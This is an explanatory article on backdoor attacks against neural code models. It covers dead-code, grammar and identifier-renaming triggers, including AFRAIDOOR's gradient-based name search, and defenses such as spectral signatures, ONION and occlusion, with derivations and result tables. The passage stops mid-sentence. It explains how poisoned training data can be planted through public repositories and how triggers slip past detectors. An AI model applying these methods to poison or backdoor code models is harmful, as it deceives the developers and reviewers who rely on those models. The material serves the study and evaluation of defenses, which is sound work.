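# Identifier-renaming and grammar triggers as tests of backdoor defenses for code models

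## Backdoored code models and what their defenses assume

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to do a programming task, such as summarizing a function, suggesting a name for it, searching a codebase, flagging a defect or writing a repair. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in the model through its training data. The model behaves normally on ordinary code, but when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it produces an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target.

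Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) say that their paper, *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, was the first to study backdoors in deep models of source code, and later work adopted their definition. The trigger is a function t that turns a program x into a slightly different program t(x). The target is a function r that turns the correct output y into the output the attacker wants. The attack works to the extent that the model F satisfies F(t(x)) = r(y). In the simplest case, r ignores y and always returns the same sentence or label.

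### How the poison gets in

Few developers train a code model from scratch. According to *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), they usually download a pre-trained model such as CodeBERT or CodeT5, fine-tune it (train it further) on task examples collected from public sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, and build the result into a product. For summarization, each example pairs a function with a sentence that describes it. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, which presents AFRAIDOOR, an attack that hides its trigger in variable names, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned on 300,000 examples, far more than anyone would read.

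The attacker takes some ordinary pairs, puts the trigger into each function and swaps the description for the target. Yang and colleagues used the sentence "This function is to load train data from the disk safely." Fine-tuning on the mixture then minimizes

Σ(clean pairs) L(M(x), y) + Σ(poisoned pairs) L(M(x′), τ)

where M is the model, L measures how far its output falls from the desired one, x′ is a function containing the trigger and τ is the target. Ordinary training lowers both sums at once. The poisoned sum is easy to lower, because in the training data the trigger goes with the target every time, and a model that picks up this shortcut can ignore the rest of the function.

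The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, can be small. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) poisoned a summarization dataset at rates of 1%, 5% and 10% with three kinds of trigger. In all nine cases CodeBERT produced the target on every triggered input, while its score on clean code changed by less than a tenth, so a developer who checked only clean performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

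An attacker can poison training data without access to the victim. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways: publishing repositories, sending pull requests to popular projects, posting snippets on developer forums, and inflating stars and forks so that data collectors pick up the poisoned code. The attacker does not know which architecture the developer will choose and has no access to the training run, but can train their own surrogate model and use it to design triggers.

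Once the product is live, the attacker still has to get a triggered input to the model, through a pull request, say, or a public interface. A malicious function with the trigger in it then arrives with a summary about loading data safely, and a reviewer who relies on summaries may pass over it. The developer has two main chances to intervene: filtering the training data before fine-tuning, and checking each input once the model is in use. (Other defenses act during training or try to clean a finished model.)

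### What a trigger in code can look like

A trigger for an image classifier can be a few odd pixels, but triggers for code models are more constrained. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions. The altered program must still compile, or a parser will discard it during data collection. It must behave as before, or tests and reviewers will catch it. The pattern must also be rare in natural code, or harmless programs will set off the backdoor. Ye and colleagues add that the trigger must survive automatic formatters and linters, which rules out whitespace triggers.

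Two kinds of trigger are common, according to *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024): dead code, meaning statements that never run, and renamed identifiers. Here is a small Python function, invented for illustration, in its clean form:

```python
def mean(values):
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / len(values)
```

With a fixed trigger, the same piece of dead code that goes into every poisoned function:

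```python
def mean(values):
    if random() < 0:
        print("fail")
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / len(values)
```

And with renamed variables:

```python
def mean(values):
    disk = 0
    for load in values:
        disk += load
    return disk / len(values)
```

The `if` statement is the one Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi inserted. Since `random()` never returns a negative number, the print statement never runs. If the file doesn't import `random`, however, the call would crash the function, and the trigger would no longer be harmless. They also tried dead code drawn at random from a probabilistic grammar, called a grammar trigger, so that each poisoned function received a different useless statement.

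The renamed version has no extra line and computes the same average, and its names are odd but legal. In AFRAIDOOR, the surrogate model determines the names separately for each function, so two poisoned functions may have none in common.

### Three assumptions

A defender who does not know the trigger has to look for something that poisoned examples share. Many defenses for code models rely on one of three such patterns.

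One assumption is that a model represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones. A trained model turns each program into a list of numbers, its representation, and if the model has learned the trigger, the representation should reflect it. A spectral defense finds the directions along which the training set's representations vary most, scores each example by its distance from the average along them, and removes the highest scorers before the developer trains again. Poisoned examples are easiest to detect when they all contain the same trigger, because their representations then cluster together. Yang and colleagues argue that their renaming triggers avoid this because they differ from program to program and already push each program toward the target, so the poisoned examples stay close to clean ones.

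Naturalness defenses assume that trigger tokens look out of place. ONION, originally designed for ordinary text, computes a language model's perplexity on the whole input, p(0), and again with word i removed, p(i). Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, so the word's suspicion score is the drop caused by deleting it, f(i) = p(0) − p(i). A nonsense word inserted into an English sentence scores high. Variable names are a harder case because programmers invent them all the time, and `disk` as the name for a running total is no stranger than many names in code on GitHub.

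Occlusion defenses need the trigger to occupy a removable part of the input. They remove or mask parts of an input and compare the outputs. If dropping one line turns "load train data from the disk" back into a sensible summary, that line was probably the trigger. This suits the version of `mean` with the inserted `if` statement, but in the renamed version no single line is the trigger. Deleting one occurrence of `disk` leaves the others in place, and deleting all of them leaves invalid Python. When Lee and colleagues built an attack, they could measure a dead-code trigger's effect by masking the inserted span, but for renamed identifiers they had to substitute a harmless name because masking would disrupt the syntax.

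A cruder remedy needs none of these assumptions. Ye and colleagues point out that a developer can rename every identifier in the dataset to a standard form, which destroys renaming triggers, and can remove dead code with static analysis. But renaming also removes much of the information a summarization model uses to determine what a function is for. Static analysis may miss some dead code, since Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi note that compilers fail to recognize even fairly simple conditions as always false.

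### Two meanings of "adaptive"

Yang and colleagues call AFRAIDOOR's triggers "adaptive", meaning that different inputs receive different triggers at different positions. Le and colleagues use the word the same way, for a third category alongside fixed and grammatical triggers. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) calls the same property "dynamic", though "input-specific" is a plainer name.

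Elsewhere in security, an adaptive attack instead means one that the adversary builds after a defense is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for testing defenses against such attacks in the context of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters at test time to fool a model, usually one that nobody has poisoned. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) does the same and calls evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility." The standard is hard to meet. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations.

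The two properties are independent. An attacker can vary the trigger from program to program without a thought for any detector, and an attacker who has studied a detector may find that one fixed trigger gets past it. AFRAIDOOR has input-specific triggers but not, strictly, an adaptive attacker: its search for names minimizes the surrogate's loss on the target and contains no term for the spectral defense, ONION or any other detector. (Yang and colleagues did choose renaming because they expected small edits to be hard to spot. They had detection in mind, just not a particular detector.)

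The literature on code models often blurs the difference between varying a trigger with each input and tuning an attack against a particular defense. Yang and colleagues warn that "the adaptive backdoor can bypass" the spectral defense and ONION, which a security reader could easily take to mean that they tuned the attack against both. A defense that stops AFRAIDOOR has passed a test against input-specific triggers, but only a separate experiment can show whether it would stop an attacker who had read its source code.

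### How to read the numbers

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model produces the target. Even an unpoisoned model can have an ASR above zero. Lee and colleagues attacked a defect detector with "not defective" as the target, and measured ASR only on defective programs. When they poisoned 0.1% of the training set (21 of 21,854 programs), one dead-code trigger reached an ASR of 70.7%. This was 14.0 percentage points above an unpoisoned model, which therefore mislabeled about 57% of those programs. Chen and colleagues report a related effect, which they call natural backdoors, in which some ordinary identifiers shift the output of models trained on clean data toward a particular label. When the target is an unusual fixed sentence, an unpoisoned model should almost never produce it, so ASR is easier to interpret on its own.

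ASR-D is the attack success rate after a defense. The developer removes the training data the detector flagged, retrains the model and measures the rate again. Yang and colleagues also run the detector on the test inputs, count every triggered input it catches as a failed attack, and divide the successful attacks by all triggered inputs. Le and colleagues divide by only the triggered inputs the detector missed. If the detector catches 90 of 100 triggered inputs and 9 of the other 10 succeed, ASR-D is 9% by Yang's formula and 90% by Le's.

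Suppose a training set contains 10,000 functions, 500 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 750 functions, 400 of them correctly.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | poisoned examples flagged ÷ all poisoned examples | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| Precision | poisoned examples flagged ÷ all examples flagged | 400 / 750 = 53% |
| False positive rate | clean examples flagged ÷ all clean examples | 350 / 9,500 = 3.7% |

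Published labels do not always match these definitions. Le and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the clean share of the flagged examples, which here would be 47%. The user study by Yang and colleagues seems to do the same. One participant found none of the AFRAIDOOR functions yet has a false positive rate of 100%, which under the standard definition would mean marking every clean function as poisoned and every poisoned one as clean. Yang and colleagues also define their "detection success rate" with the formula for precision, but the 99.33% average they report for fixed triggers must be recall, because the detector in that setting flags one and a half times as many examples as there are poisoned ones, which limits precision to 67%.

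High recall does not guarantee a safe model. In the example, 100 poisoned functions remain among 9,250, about 1.1%, and Le and colleagues' attacks still succeeded every time when 1% of the data was poisoned. Across their experiments, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with how well the defense suppressed the attack, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Recall also needs to be compared with chance. A defender who flags 5% of the data at random will catch, on average, 5% of the poison, whatever the poisoning rate, so chance recall always equals the share of the data flagged. The detector in the example flags 7.5% of the functions, so its chance recall is 7.5%, and its actual recall of 80% is far higher. A recall of 7% would have been no better than chance, and 1% would have meant that its scores ranked poisoned functions as more ordinary than clean ones.

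## 2020: Dead code drawn from a grammar, and the spectral test that caught it

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attacked two kinds of model that predict a function's name from its body, using about 490,000 Java methods (the java-small dataset) and about 408,000 Python functions (csn-python). Seq2seq takes code as a sequence of tokens, while code2seq takes a sample of paths through the program's syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions nest. Both have an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which produces the name one word at a time and uses attention to reweight the encoder's vectors for each word.

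To poison a dataset, they added triggered copies of some of its functions and kept the clean originals. In the static-target experiments, the copies made up 1% or 5% of the data, and all were named "create entry", a name picked at random. In the dynamic-target experiments, the copies made up 5% or 10%, and each kept its correct name with "new" in front. Because every poisoned function had a clean twin in the dataset, a search for near-duplicates might have exposed many of them. An attacker could avoid this by poisoning functions that weren't already in the dataset.

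### Drawing a trigger

The fixed trigger was the `if random() < 0: print("fail")` statement shown earlier, always at the top of the function. For the grammar trigger, they wrote a probabilistic grammar, a set of rewriting rules in which each symbol has several possible replacements with set probabilities. With the symbols renamed for readability, the rules are:

```
trigger   →  keyword condition: body("message")
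keyword   →  if | while
condition →  function operator constant
function  →  sin(a) | cos(a) | exp(a) | sqrt(a) | random()
body      →  print | raise Exception
message   →  one of twelve words such as "alert" | four random letters
```

Here a is a random number between 0 and 1, the constant is a random number between −100 and 100, both have two decimals, and the operator is one of five comparisons. To draw a trigger, start with the keyword and suppose it comes out as `while`. The function comes out as `sqrt` with a = 0.37, the operator as `>`, the constant as 63.18, the body as `raise Exception` and the message as four random letters, "qzvd". In the averaging function from the previous section, the result is:

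```python
def mean(values):
    while sqrt(0.37) > 63.18:
        raise Exception("qzvd")
    total = 0
    for v in values:
        total += v
    return total / len(values)
```

The square root of 0.37 is about 0.61, so the loop never starts. If the constant had been −63.18, the condition would have been true and the function would have crashed on every call. The attacker must therefore keep only conditions that are false, as Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi did.

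The numbers and messages make nearly every trigger textually unique, but the triggers share a small set of skeletons. Two keywords, five functions and two bodies give 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 skeletons, or 100 if the five operators count as well. Poisoning java-small at 5% takes about 25,800 triggered methods, so each of the 20 skeletons appears in roughly 1,300 of them, or about 250 at 1%. The conditions are also similar. All five functions return values between 0 and 2.72 on these arguments, while the constant is usually tens away from that range, so a false condition nearly always pairs `<` with a negative constant and `>` with a positive one. The grammar can almost generate the fixed trigger too, since four random letters can spell "fail".

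Varying the trigger did little to weaken the attack. With a static target and 1% poisoning, the grammar trigger had an ASR of 97.2% against seq2seq on Java and 96.9% on Python, compared with 99.9% and 97.8% for the fixed trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had expected varied triggers to be harder to plant and called the result surprising. The clearest gap was for code2seq on Python at 1% poisoning, where the grammar trigger reached 78.0% and the fixed one 97.9%, though both were above 98% at 5%. Both triggers were much less effective with dynamic targets. At 10% poisoning, their ASR was 59% to 70% on Java and never above 19% on Python.

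### Why a compiler leaves it in

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi argue that a compiler's dead-code elimination pass would miss such triggers because compilers use only simple analyses. Their example is the condition sin(x) < −2, which is false for every x. The industrial compiler clang/LLVM cannot determine this even at its highest optimization level. JBMC, a Java verifier that uses a logic solver to try to prove properties of programs, also fails on this condition, and an attacker could easily write harder ones.

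But the triggers actually used are easier to remove than that example. `sqrt(0.37) > 63.18` contains no variable, so a tool can find that it is false by evaluating it. The standard Python interpreter does not do this in advance, partly because a program can redefine `sqrt`. Only `random()`, which appears in a fifth of the triggers, has a value that can't be known before the program runs. The compiler argument shows that an attacker can build dead code that resists removal, but a tool that evaluates such expressions could remove most of what this grammar produces.

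### The spectral test

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed the test for image classifiers. They planted backdoors in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by adding a pixel or a small shape to some images and changing their labels. They expected a network in training to amplify the trigger, so that poisoned inputs stand apart in its representations even when they do not in the raw pixels. The procedure, applied to programs, is:

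1. Train the model on all the data, poison included.
2. Record the model's representation R(x) of every training program x, a vector of d numbers.
3. Compute the average representation R̂ and subtract it from each one. Stack the results in a matrix M, one row per program.
4. Find the top right singular vector v of M, which is the direction along which the centered representations vary most.
5. Give each program the outlier score s(x) = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².
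6. Remove the programs with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisoned ones, and train a new model from scratch.

The factor of 1.5 allows for some errors in the ranking, but it means that even with a perfect ranking, the defense removes one clean program for every two poisoned ones. This did little harm on Java, where the retrained seq2seq models had F1 scores (a measure of overlap between predicted and correct names) between 36.0 and 36.8, against 36.4 for a model trained without poisoned data. On Python, removing 15% of the data in the dynamic-target experiments lowered F1 by two to three points from a baseline of 26.7. The defender also has to supply the poisoning rate. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used the true rate, which a real defender would not know.

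Adapting the procedure to source code required three changes. Tran and colleagues applied the test to each class separately, so poisoned examples made up a larger share of the data being tested. For example, 250 bad images are 5% of a class of 5,000 but only about 0.5% of the whole training set. Function names are sequences of words and don't divide programs into a few classes, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi had to rank the whole dataset at once.

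They chose two candidates for R(x), since code models have no single agreed layer to use. The first is the encoder output, which summarizes the program. In seq2seq it is the final state of the recurrent network, and in code2seq it is the average of all the path encodings. The second candidate is the context vectors, the attention-weighted mixtures that the decoder uses, one for each word of the predicted name. With context vectors, a program has several vectors, and its outlier score is the highest of their scores.

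The remaining change was to the direction itself. One singular vector was often not enough to find the poison, so they took the top k, stacked them in a matrix V and scored each program by the length of its projection:

s(x) = ‖(R(x) − R̂)Vᵀ‖₂

With k = 1, this produces the same ranking as before. They attribute the need for more vectors to the complexity of the triggers, since a pixel is a simple change but a new statement alters a program's structure and may affect its representation along many dimensions. In several experiments with context vectors, recall was low at k = 1 and rose sharply as k grew, especially at low poisoning rates. The rise was not steady, and they chose k = 10 as a compromise between performance and computation.

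It makes sense that more vectors do not always help, because each added direction also brings in the ordinary variation of clean programs, and the formula weights all directions equally. A long or unusual clean function that lies far out along the first vector can outscore a poisoned one that is extreme only along the seventh. Later work still used k = 10 by default, until Le and colleagues found in 2025 that the best k depends on the poisoning rate.

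### How far the poison must shift

Whether the test works depends on how much variance the poison adds. Suppose a share e of the programs is poisoned and the average poisoned representation lies a distance D from the average clean one. Along the line through the two averages, put the clean average at 0 and the poisoned average at D. The overall average is then eD, which leaves the clean group eD away from it on one side and the poisoned group (1 − e)D away on the other. The separation between the groups contributes a variance of

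(1 − e)(eD)² + e((1 − e)D)² = e(1 − e)D²

on top of the ordinary scatter within each group. The same term appears in the proof by Tran and colleagues.

Now let σ be the standard deviation of clean programs along the direction where they vary most. If clean programs vary little along the line of the shift, the poison supplies the top singular vector only when e(1 − e)D² is greater than σ², which means

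D > σ / √(e(1 − e))

At 5% poisoning the shift has to exceed about 4.6 clean standard deviations, and at 1% about 10. A smaller shift is enough if clean programs already vary a lot in the same direction, because their variance adds to the variance the shift creates.

Tran and colleagues prove that a stricter condition, D² ≥ 6σ²/e, is sufficient for separating the two groups up to an error e, where σ² now bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. When it holds, some cut-off along the top singular vector has less than a fraction e of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction e of the poisoned ones short of it. The condition is not necessary, and they call their constants somewhat arbitrary.

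| Poisoning rate | Shift needed to supply the top direction | Shift that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3σ | 7.7σ |
| 5% | 4.6σ | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 10.1σ | 24.5σ |

Measurements on images are consistent with this. Tran and colleagues found that the three largest singular values for clean CIFAR-10 birds were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added poisoned planes labeled as birds, the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poison seems to have added a new top direction, so that the old first and second directions became the second and third.

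The derivation also shows why changing only the poisoning rate can turn a near-perfect test into a useless one. Suppose the shift is 6σ. At 5% poisoning, it adds 1.71σ² of variance and becomes the top direction. At 1%, it adds only 0.36σ², which is less than the variance along the clean data's widest direction, so the top singular vector no longer points along the shift. The poisoned programs are still almost 6σ from the average in the direction of the shift, and a defender who knew that direction could easily remove them. Using ten singular vectors instead of one helps because the shift's direction then only has to rank among the top ten.

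The spectral test can even increase the share of poison in the data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which clean data vary little along the line of the shift and a lot in every other direction. The top direction of the mixed data is then almost at right angles to the shift, and the poisoned points land near the center of the clean ones along it. Filtering by distance from the center removes clean data and leaves the poison. A remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that clean data vary equally in all directions, but it works only if the defender can estimate the clean variation from contaminated data. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) uses robust statistics for this estimate, a step the 2020 test lacked.

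### What the test caught and what it missed

In every run, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi removed a share of the data equal to 1.5 times the poisoning rate, so removing samples at random would give a recall of 1.5% at 1% poisoning, 7.5% at 5% and 15% at 10%. The table gives their static-target results with k = 10. Each cell shows recall, then the retrained model's attack success rate, both in percent.

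| Model, data, poisoning rate | Fixed trigger, encoder output | Fixed trigger, context vectors | Grammar trigger, encoder output | Grammar trigger, context vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java, 1% | 99.6 / 0 | 0 / 99.9 | 3.9 / 97.6 | 0 / 98.0 |
| seq2seq, Java, 5% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| seq2seq, Python, 1% | 100 / 0 | 56.6 / 98.7 | 99.8 / 0 | 35.7 / 93.5 |
| seq2seq, Python, 5% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99.9 / 0 |
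| code2seq, Java, 1% | 0 / 92.2 | 64.5 / 88.6 | 0 / 93.9 | 34.2 / 92.8 |
| code2seq, Java, 5% | 17.6 / 97.8 | 96.9 / 2.2 | 6.0 / 97.9 | 96.0 / 31.6 |
| code2seq, Python, 1% | 0.4 / 98.2 | 96.6 / 0.08 | 0.5 / 75.9 | 83.8 / 0.04 |
| code2seq, Python, 5% | 4.5 / 98.8 | 97.3 / 0.24 | 4.5 / 98.6 | 97.2 / 0.02 |

Seq2seq was an easy case at 5% poisoning, with recall of at least 99.9% for both triggers, both languages and both representations. The retrained models never produced the target.

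Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi single out one exception, the grammar trigger on Java at a 1% poisoning rate. With encoder output, the test found 3.9% of the poison, hardly more than chance, and the attack still worked 97.6% of the time after cleaning (98.6% according to the paper's appendix). In the same setting, the test found 99.6% of the poison with the fixed trigger, so variety did help the attacker here. A plausible reason is that 20 different skeletons share a smaller shift than a single repeated line produces, large enough to stand out at 5% but not at 1%. However, nobody measured the shift, and on Python the test found 99.8% of the poison with the same grammar trigger at the same rate.

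In the paper's results, the spectral test also failed for code2seq on Java at a 1% poisoning rate. With the better representation, it found 64.5% of the fixed-trigger poison and 34.2% of the grammar-trigger poison, far above chance, but the attacks still succeeded about nine times in ten.

Detection in code2seq also depended heavily on the choice of representation. At 5% on Java, the test found 6.0% of the grammar-trigger poison with encoder output, which is below the chance level of 7.5%, and 96.0% with context vectors. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi attribute this to code2seq's encoder output being a plain average over all the sampled paths. The few paths that pass through the trigger have little effect on that average, whereas attention can pick them out. For seq2seq at 1%, encoder output did far better than context vectors. A defender could match the representation to the architecture,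 but would have no labels to check the choice. Very simple representations failed everywhere. For example, the average of seq2seq's input embeddings, its initial vectors for each token, gave recalls between 1.0% and 3.6% on Java, all below chance.

The spectral test caught 96.0% of the methods poisoned with the grammar trigger, but the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time. On java-small, the missed 4% of 25,800 poisoned methods is about 1,000, or 0.22% of the cleaned training set. For the fixed trigger, the test missed about 800, or 0.17%, and the attack succeeded only 2.2% of the time. In the 1% experiments with context vectors, the remaining poison was 0.36% of the data for the fixed trigger and 0.67% for the grammar trigger, and the success rates were 88.6% and 92.8%. For code2seq on Java, the attack seems to start working somewhere around 0.2% to 0.4% poison, so one detector can stop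 it while another with almost the same recall does not.

The difference between 31.6% and 2.2% may not be a property of grammar triggers, because the order reversed in the dynamic-target experiments. There, at 10% poisoning on the same model and data, recall was 97.7% for the fixed trigger and 97.6% for the grammar trigger, but 20.3% of fixed-trigger attacks survived and only 0.1% of grammar-trigger attacks did. With so little poison left, which examples remain, or variation between training runs, may matter as much as the kind of trigger.

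Recall also differed more between representations when targets were dynamic. On Java at 5% poisoning, the spectral test found 48.2% of the fixed-trigger poison and 98.6% of the grammar-trigger poison using seq2seq's encoder output, but 99.8% and 6.7% using context vectors, so neither representation was reliable for both triggers. At 10%, averaging a program's context vectors instead of taking the highest score cut recall for the fixed trigger from 98.6% to 4.8%. This is probably because only the first word of the name changes, so the average mixes one vector that reveals the backdoor with several ordinary ones.

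### What grammar triggers put to the test

A grammar trigger defeats a search for repeated text, but it is much less effective if the defender first replaces every number and string with a placeholder. The 25,800 poisoned Java methods then share 100 opening statements, with about 260 methods to each.

The spectral test relies on a common shift in the representations rather than on repeated text, and the 20 skeletons evidently produced one. If each skeleton had shifted the representation in its own separate direction, each would have accounted for only 0.25% of the data at 5% poisoning. By the formula above, any one of them would then have needed a shift of about 20σ to produce the top direction, or about 45σ at 1% poisoning. Recall near 100% with ten singular vectors is much easier to explain if all 20 skeletons moved programs the same way.

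Two things could plausibly cause that common shift, and the experiments do not separate them. The triggers all have a similar shape, a condition that compares a small number with a constant, followed by a print or an exception. The poisoned examples also all push the model toward the same output. The Python results with dynamic targets suggest that the shape alone has some effect. Recall was at least 92% for both triggers and both representations even though the seq2seq model produced the backdoor output less than a fifth of the time, so the model still represented the triggered programs distinctly.

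A later experiment on code search suggests that the model's output affects how well the spectral test works. *You See What I Want You to See* (2022) poisoned models that match a programmer's question to code, so that code with the trigger would rank higher for questions containing a chosen word such as "file". Its grammar was even narrower than the 2020 one. It always imports Python's logging module and opens a loop over an empty range, and only the range, the severity level and the message vary. But the spectral test found only 3.1% to 9.8% of the grammar-trigger poison across three models. On two of the three, it flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than guessing.

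In this attack the poisoned code stays paired with a question that fits it, so no single wrong answer pulls every poisoned example in one direction. The comparison with 2020 is loose, because the models and the task differ and this version of the test used only one singular vector. But the test's recall was similar on fixed triggers, at 6.1%, 7.8% and 26.7%, so the variety of the grammar cannot be why the test failed.

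Neither grammar depends on the program that receives the trigger. The same `while sqrt(0.37) > 63.18` could go into a sorting routine or a file parser, and training determines its effect on the model. The 2020 results therefore don't show what happens when the attacker fits each trigger to its program, or adds no statement at all. Yang and colleagues raised that question in 2023, after noting that the spectral test had detected both fixed and grammar triggers at high rates on simple code models.

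## 2023: How AFRAIDOOR turns variable names into triggers

Yang and colleagues based AFRAIDOOR, short for "Adversarial Feature as Adaptive Backdoor", on adversarial attacks. Earlier researchers had shown that renaming a program's variables can make a trained code model give a wrong output, even though the program behaves as before. Such a renamed program, called an adversarial example, works without poisoned training data. AFRAIDOOR searches for such names before the victim model exists and uses them as triggers in its poisoned examples.

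### Choosing the names

The search needs a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. Since the attacker doesn't know which architecture the victim will use, Yang and colleagues trained a simple surrogate to predict method names from clean code. It was a seq2seq model made of a two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network that reads code one token at a time) with a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, and its small size also made the search faster. The victims were CodeBERT, PLBART and CodeT5, all much larger pre-trained models, so the triggers had to work across architectures. However, the functions to be poisoned came from the dataset used to train the surrogate, so the triggers didn't have to transfer to new data. *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation* criticizes this advantage as unrealistic.

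For each function, the search goes through these steps:

1. Replace every local variable name with the same placeholder, which stands for an unknown word. The result is the program sketch. It keeps the structure of the function and loses the names.
2. Run the surrogate on the sketch, measure the loss against the target, and compute the gradient of that loss at every input position. The gradient at a position has one number for each token in the vocabulary.
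3. For each variable, average the gradients over all the positions where it occurs.
4. Take the token with the smallest average as the new name.
5. If that token is a reserved word, or the program already uses it, take the next smallest until one is valid.

The smallest number is the best choice because of a linear approximation. Let g_i[w] be the gradient at position i for token w, let u be the placeholder, and let P be the set of positions where the variable occurs. Putting w at all of those positions changes the loss by roughly

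Σ(i in P) (g_i[w] − g_i[u]) = |P| · (ḡ[w] − ḡ[u])

where ḡ is the average over P. The term ḡ[u] is the same for every candidate, so the token with the smallest ḡ[w] promises the largest drop in loss. The average matters because a renaming has to change every occurrence at once, and a name that favors the target in one place may work against it in another.

This is a rough estimate. The surrogate runs once per function, with all the variables blank, so the algorithm chooses each name without considering the others, except to avoid duplicates. It also never checks whether the surrogate produces the target on the renamed function. The algorithm ignores the original names, so two functions that differ only in their variable names have the same sketch and receive the same trigger.

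### A worked example

The function is the `mean` example from the first section, and all the numbers are invented. To keep the example small, the parameter `values` stays as it is. The sketch is then:

```python
def mean(values):
    ____ = 0
    for ____ in values:
        ____ += ____
    return ____ / len(values)
```

The variable `total` filled three of the blanks and `v` filled two. Suppose the vocabulary has only four candidates:

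| Candidate | Gradients for `total` | Average | Gradients for `v` | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | −0.9, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.70 | −0.1, −0.3 | −0.20 |
| `disk` | −0.3, −0.6, −0.9 | −0.60 | −0.5, −0.7 | −0.60 |
| `load` | −0.2, −0.5, −0.2 | −0.30 | −0.6, −0.4 | −0.50 |
| `count` | 0.1, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.10 |

For `total`, `return` has the smallest average but is a reserved word in Python, so the search moves on to `disk`. For `v`, `disk` would be best, but the program now uses it, so `v` becomes `load`. These replacements give the renamed function from the first section.

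If the placeholder's averages are zero, the estimated change in loss is 3 × (−0.60) + 2 × (−0.50) = −2.8. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the target, and starts at 6.0. It falls to 3.2, and the probability rises from about 0.25% to about 4%, but the surrogate would probably still output something else. The attacker still adds the function to the training set with the target as its label, and training must strengthen this small effect until the victim model reliably outputs the target.

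To attack the deployed model, the attacker runs the same search, with the same surrogate, on the malicious function. The trigger names therefore depend on the program, and the backdoor has to work on functions that weren't in the victim's training data. Averaged over the three victims, AFRAIDOOR's ASR was 95.9% on summarization and 97.8% on method naming, compared with 100% for fixed and grammar triggers. On clean code, the victims' BLEU scores (a measure of overlap with reference text, from 0 to 100) changed by at most 0.71 points.

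### Three reasons for stealth

Yang and colleagues give three reasons why these triggers should be harder to detect than dead code. Renaming edits single tokens, while dead code adds a block and changes the control flow, so renamed programs should stay closer to clean ones. The new names also bring each program close to the point where an unpoisoned model would predict the target label, or even past it. And because every program gets its own names, the poisoned programs should not cluster together.

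Spreading the edits across the function matters more against occlusion defenses than keeping them small, because deleting one line leaves trigger names on the others. In a long function, renaming can change more tokens than a dead-code statement adds.

The argument by Yang and colleagues is harder to apply to the spectral defense, which measures how far a program moves in the model's representation. Adversarial names are small edits, but the search selects them for their large effect on a model. Yang and colleagues illustrate their reasons with a diagram of clean and poisoned examples around the original decision boundary. The spectral test instead uses representations from a model already trained on the poisoned data, which may have amplified the trigger, as Tran and colleagues expected to happen with images.

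Varying the triggers doesn't guarantee that the poison evades this test either. The variance that the poison adds, e(1 − e)D², depends on the distance D between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one. If the triggers moved programs in unrelated directions, the movements would largely cancel and D would be small. But the search aims every program at the same target, and averaging preserves whatever the movements have in common. Yang and colleagues chose a targeted attack over an untargeted one because its adversarial features are "closer" from one input to the next, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the poisoned examples don't cluster. Without some such regularity, the victim model also could not generalize the backdoor to new functions. Counting how often each name was chosen would be a good first step toward measuring how much the triggers overlap.

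The best remaining argument for a small D is the push toward the target. If a poisoned function already resembles clean functions labeled with the target, the victim model has little to learn that would set it apart. This should work better for method naming, where the target was "load data" and real functions have that name, than for summarization, where hardly any clean function can have had the attacker's exact sentence as its description. The surrogate had also trained on method naming. Yet in AFRAIDOOR's tests the spectral defense found about 30% of the poison in method naming and under 2% in summarization, the reverse of the expected result. The tasks differ in other respects, so the comparison doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that much of the poison escaped detection for some other reason.

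None of the three reasons bears directly on naturalness defenses. ONION examines one input at a time, so it is unaffected by whether other programs received the same names. The attacker may benefit from drawing names from the surrogate's vocabulary, which probably consists of common tokens rather than random strings. But the search doesn't consider whether `disk` is a sensible name for a running total, so a language model that is good enough at judging names in context might still rate the program as unnatural.

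### What the search optimizes

The formal objective has a single ingredient. With C for the surrogate, I for the procedure that inserts the names and τ for the target, the search tries to find

min over I of Σ L_C(I(x), τ)

where the sum runs over the programs x. An attacker who wanted to evade a particular detector would minimize something like

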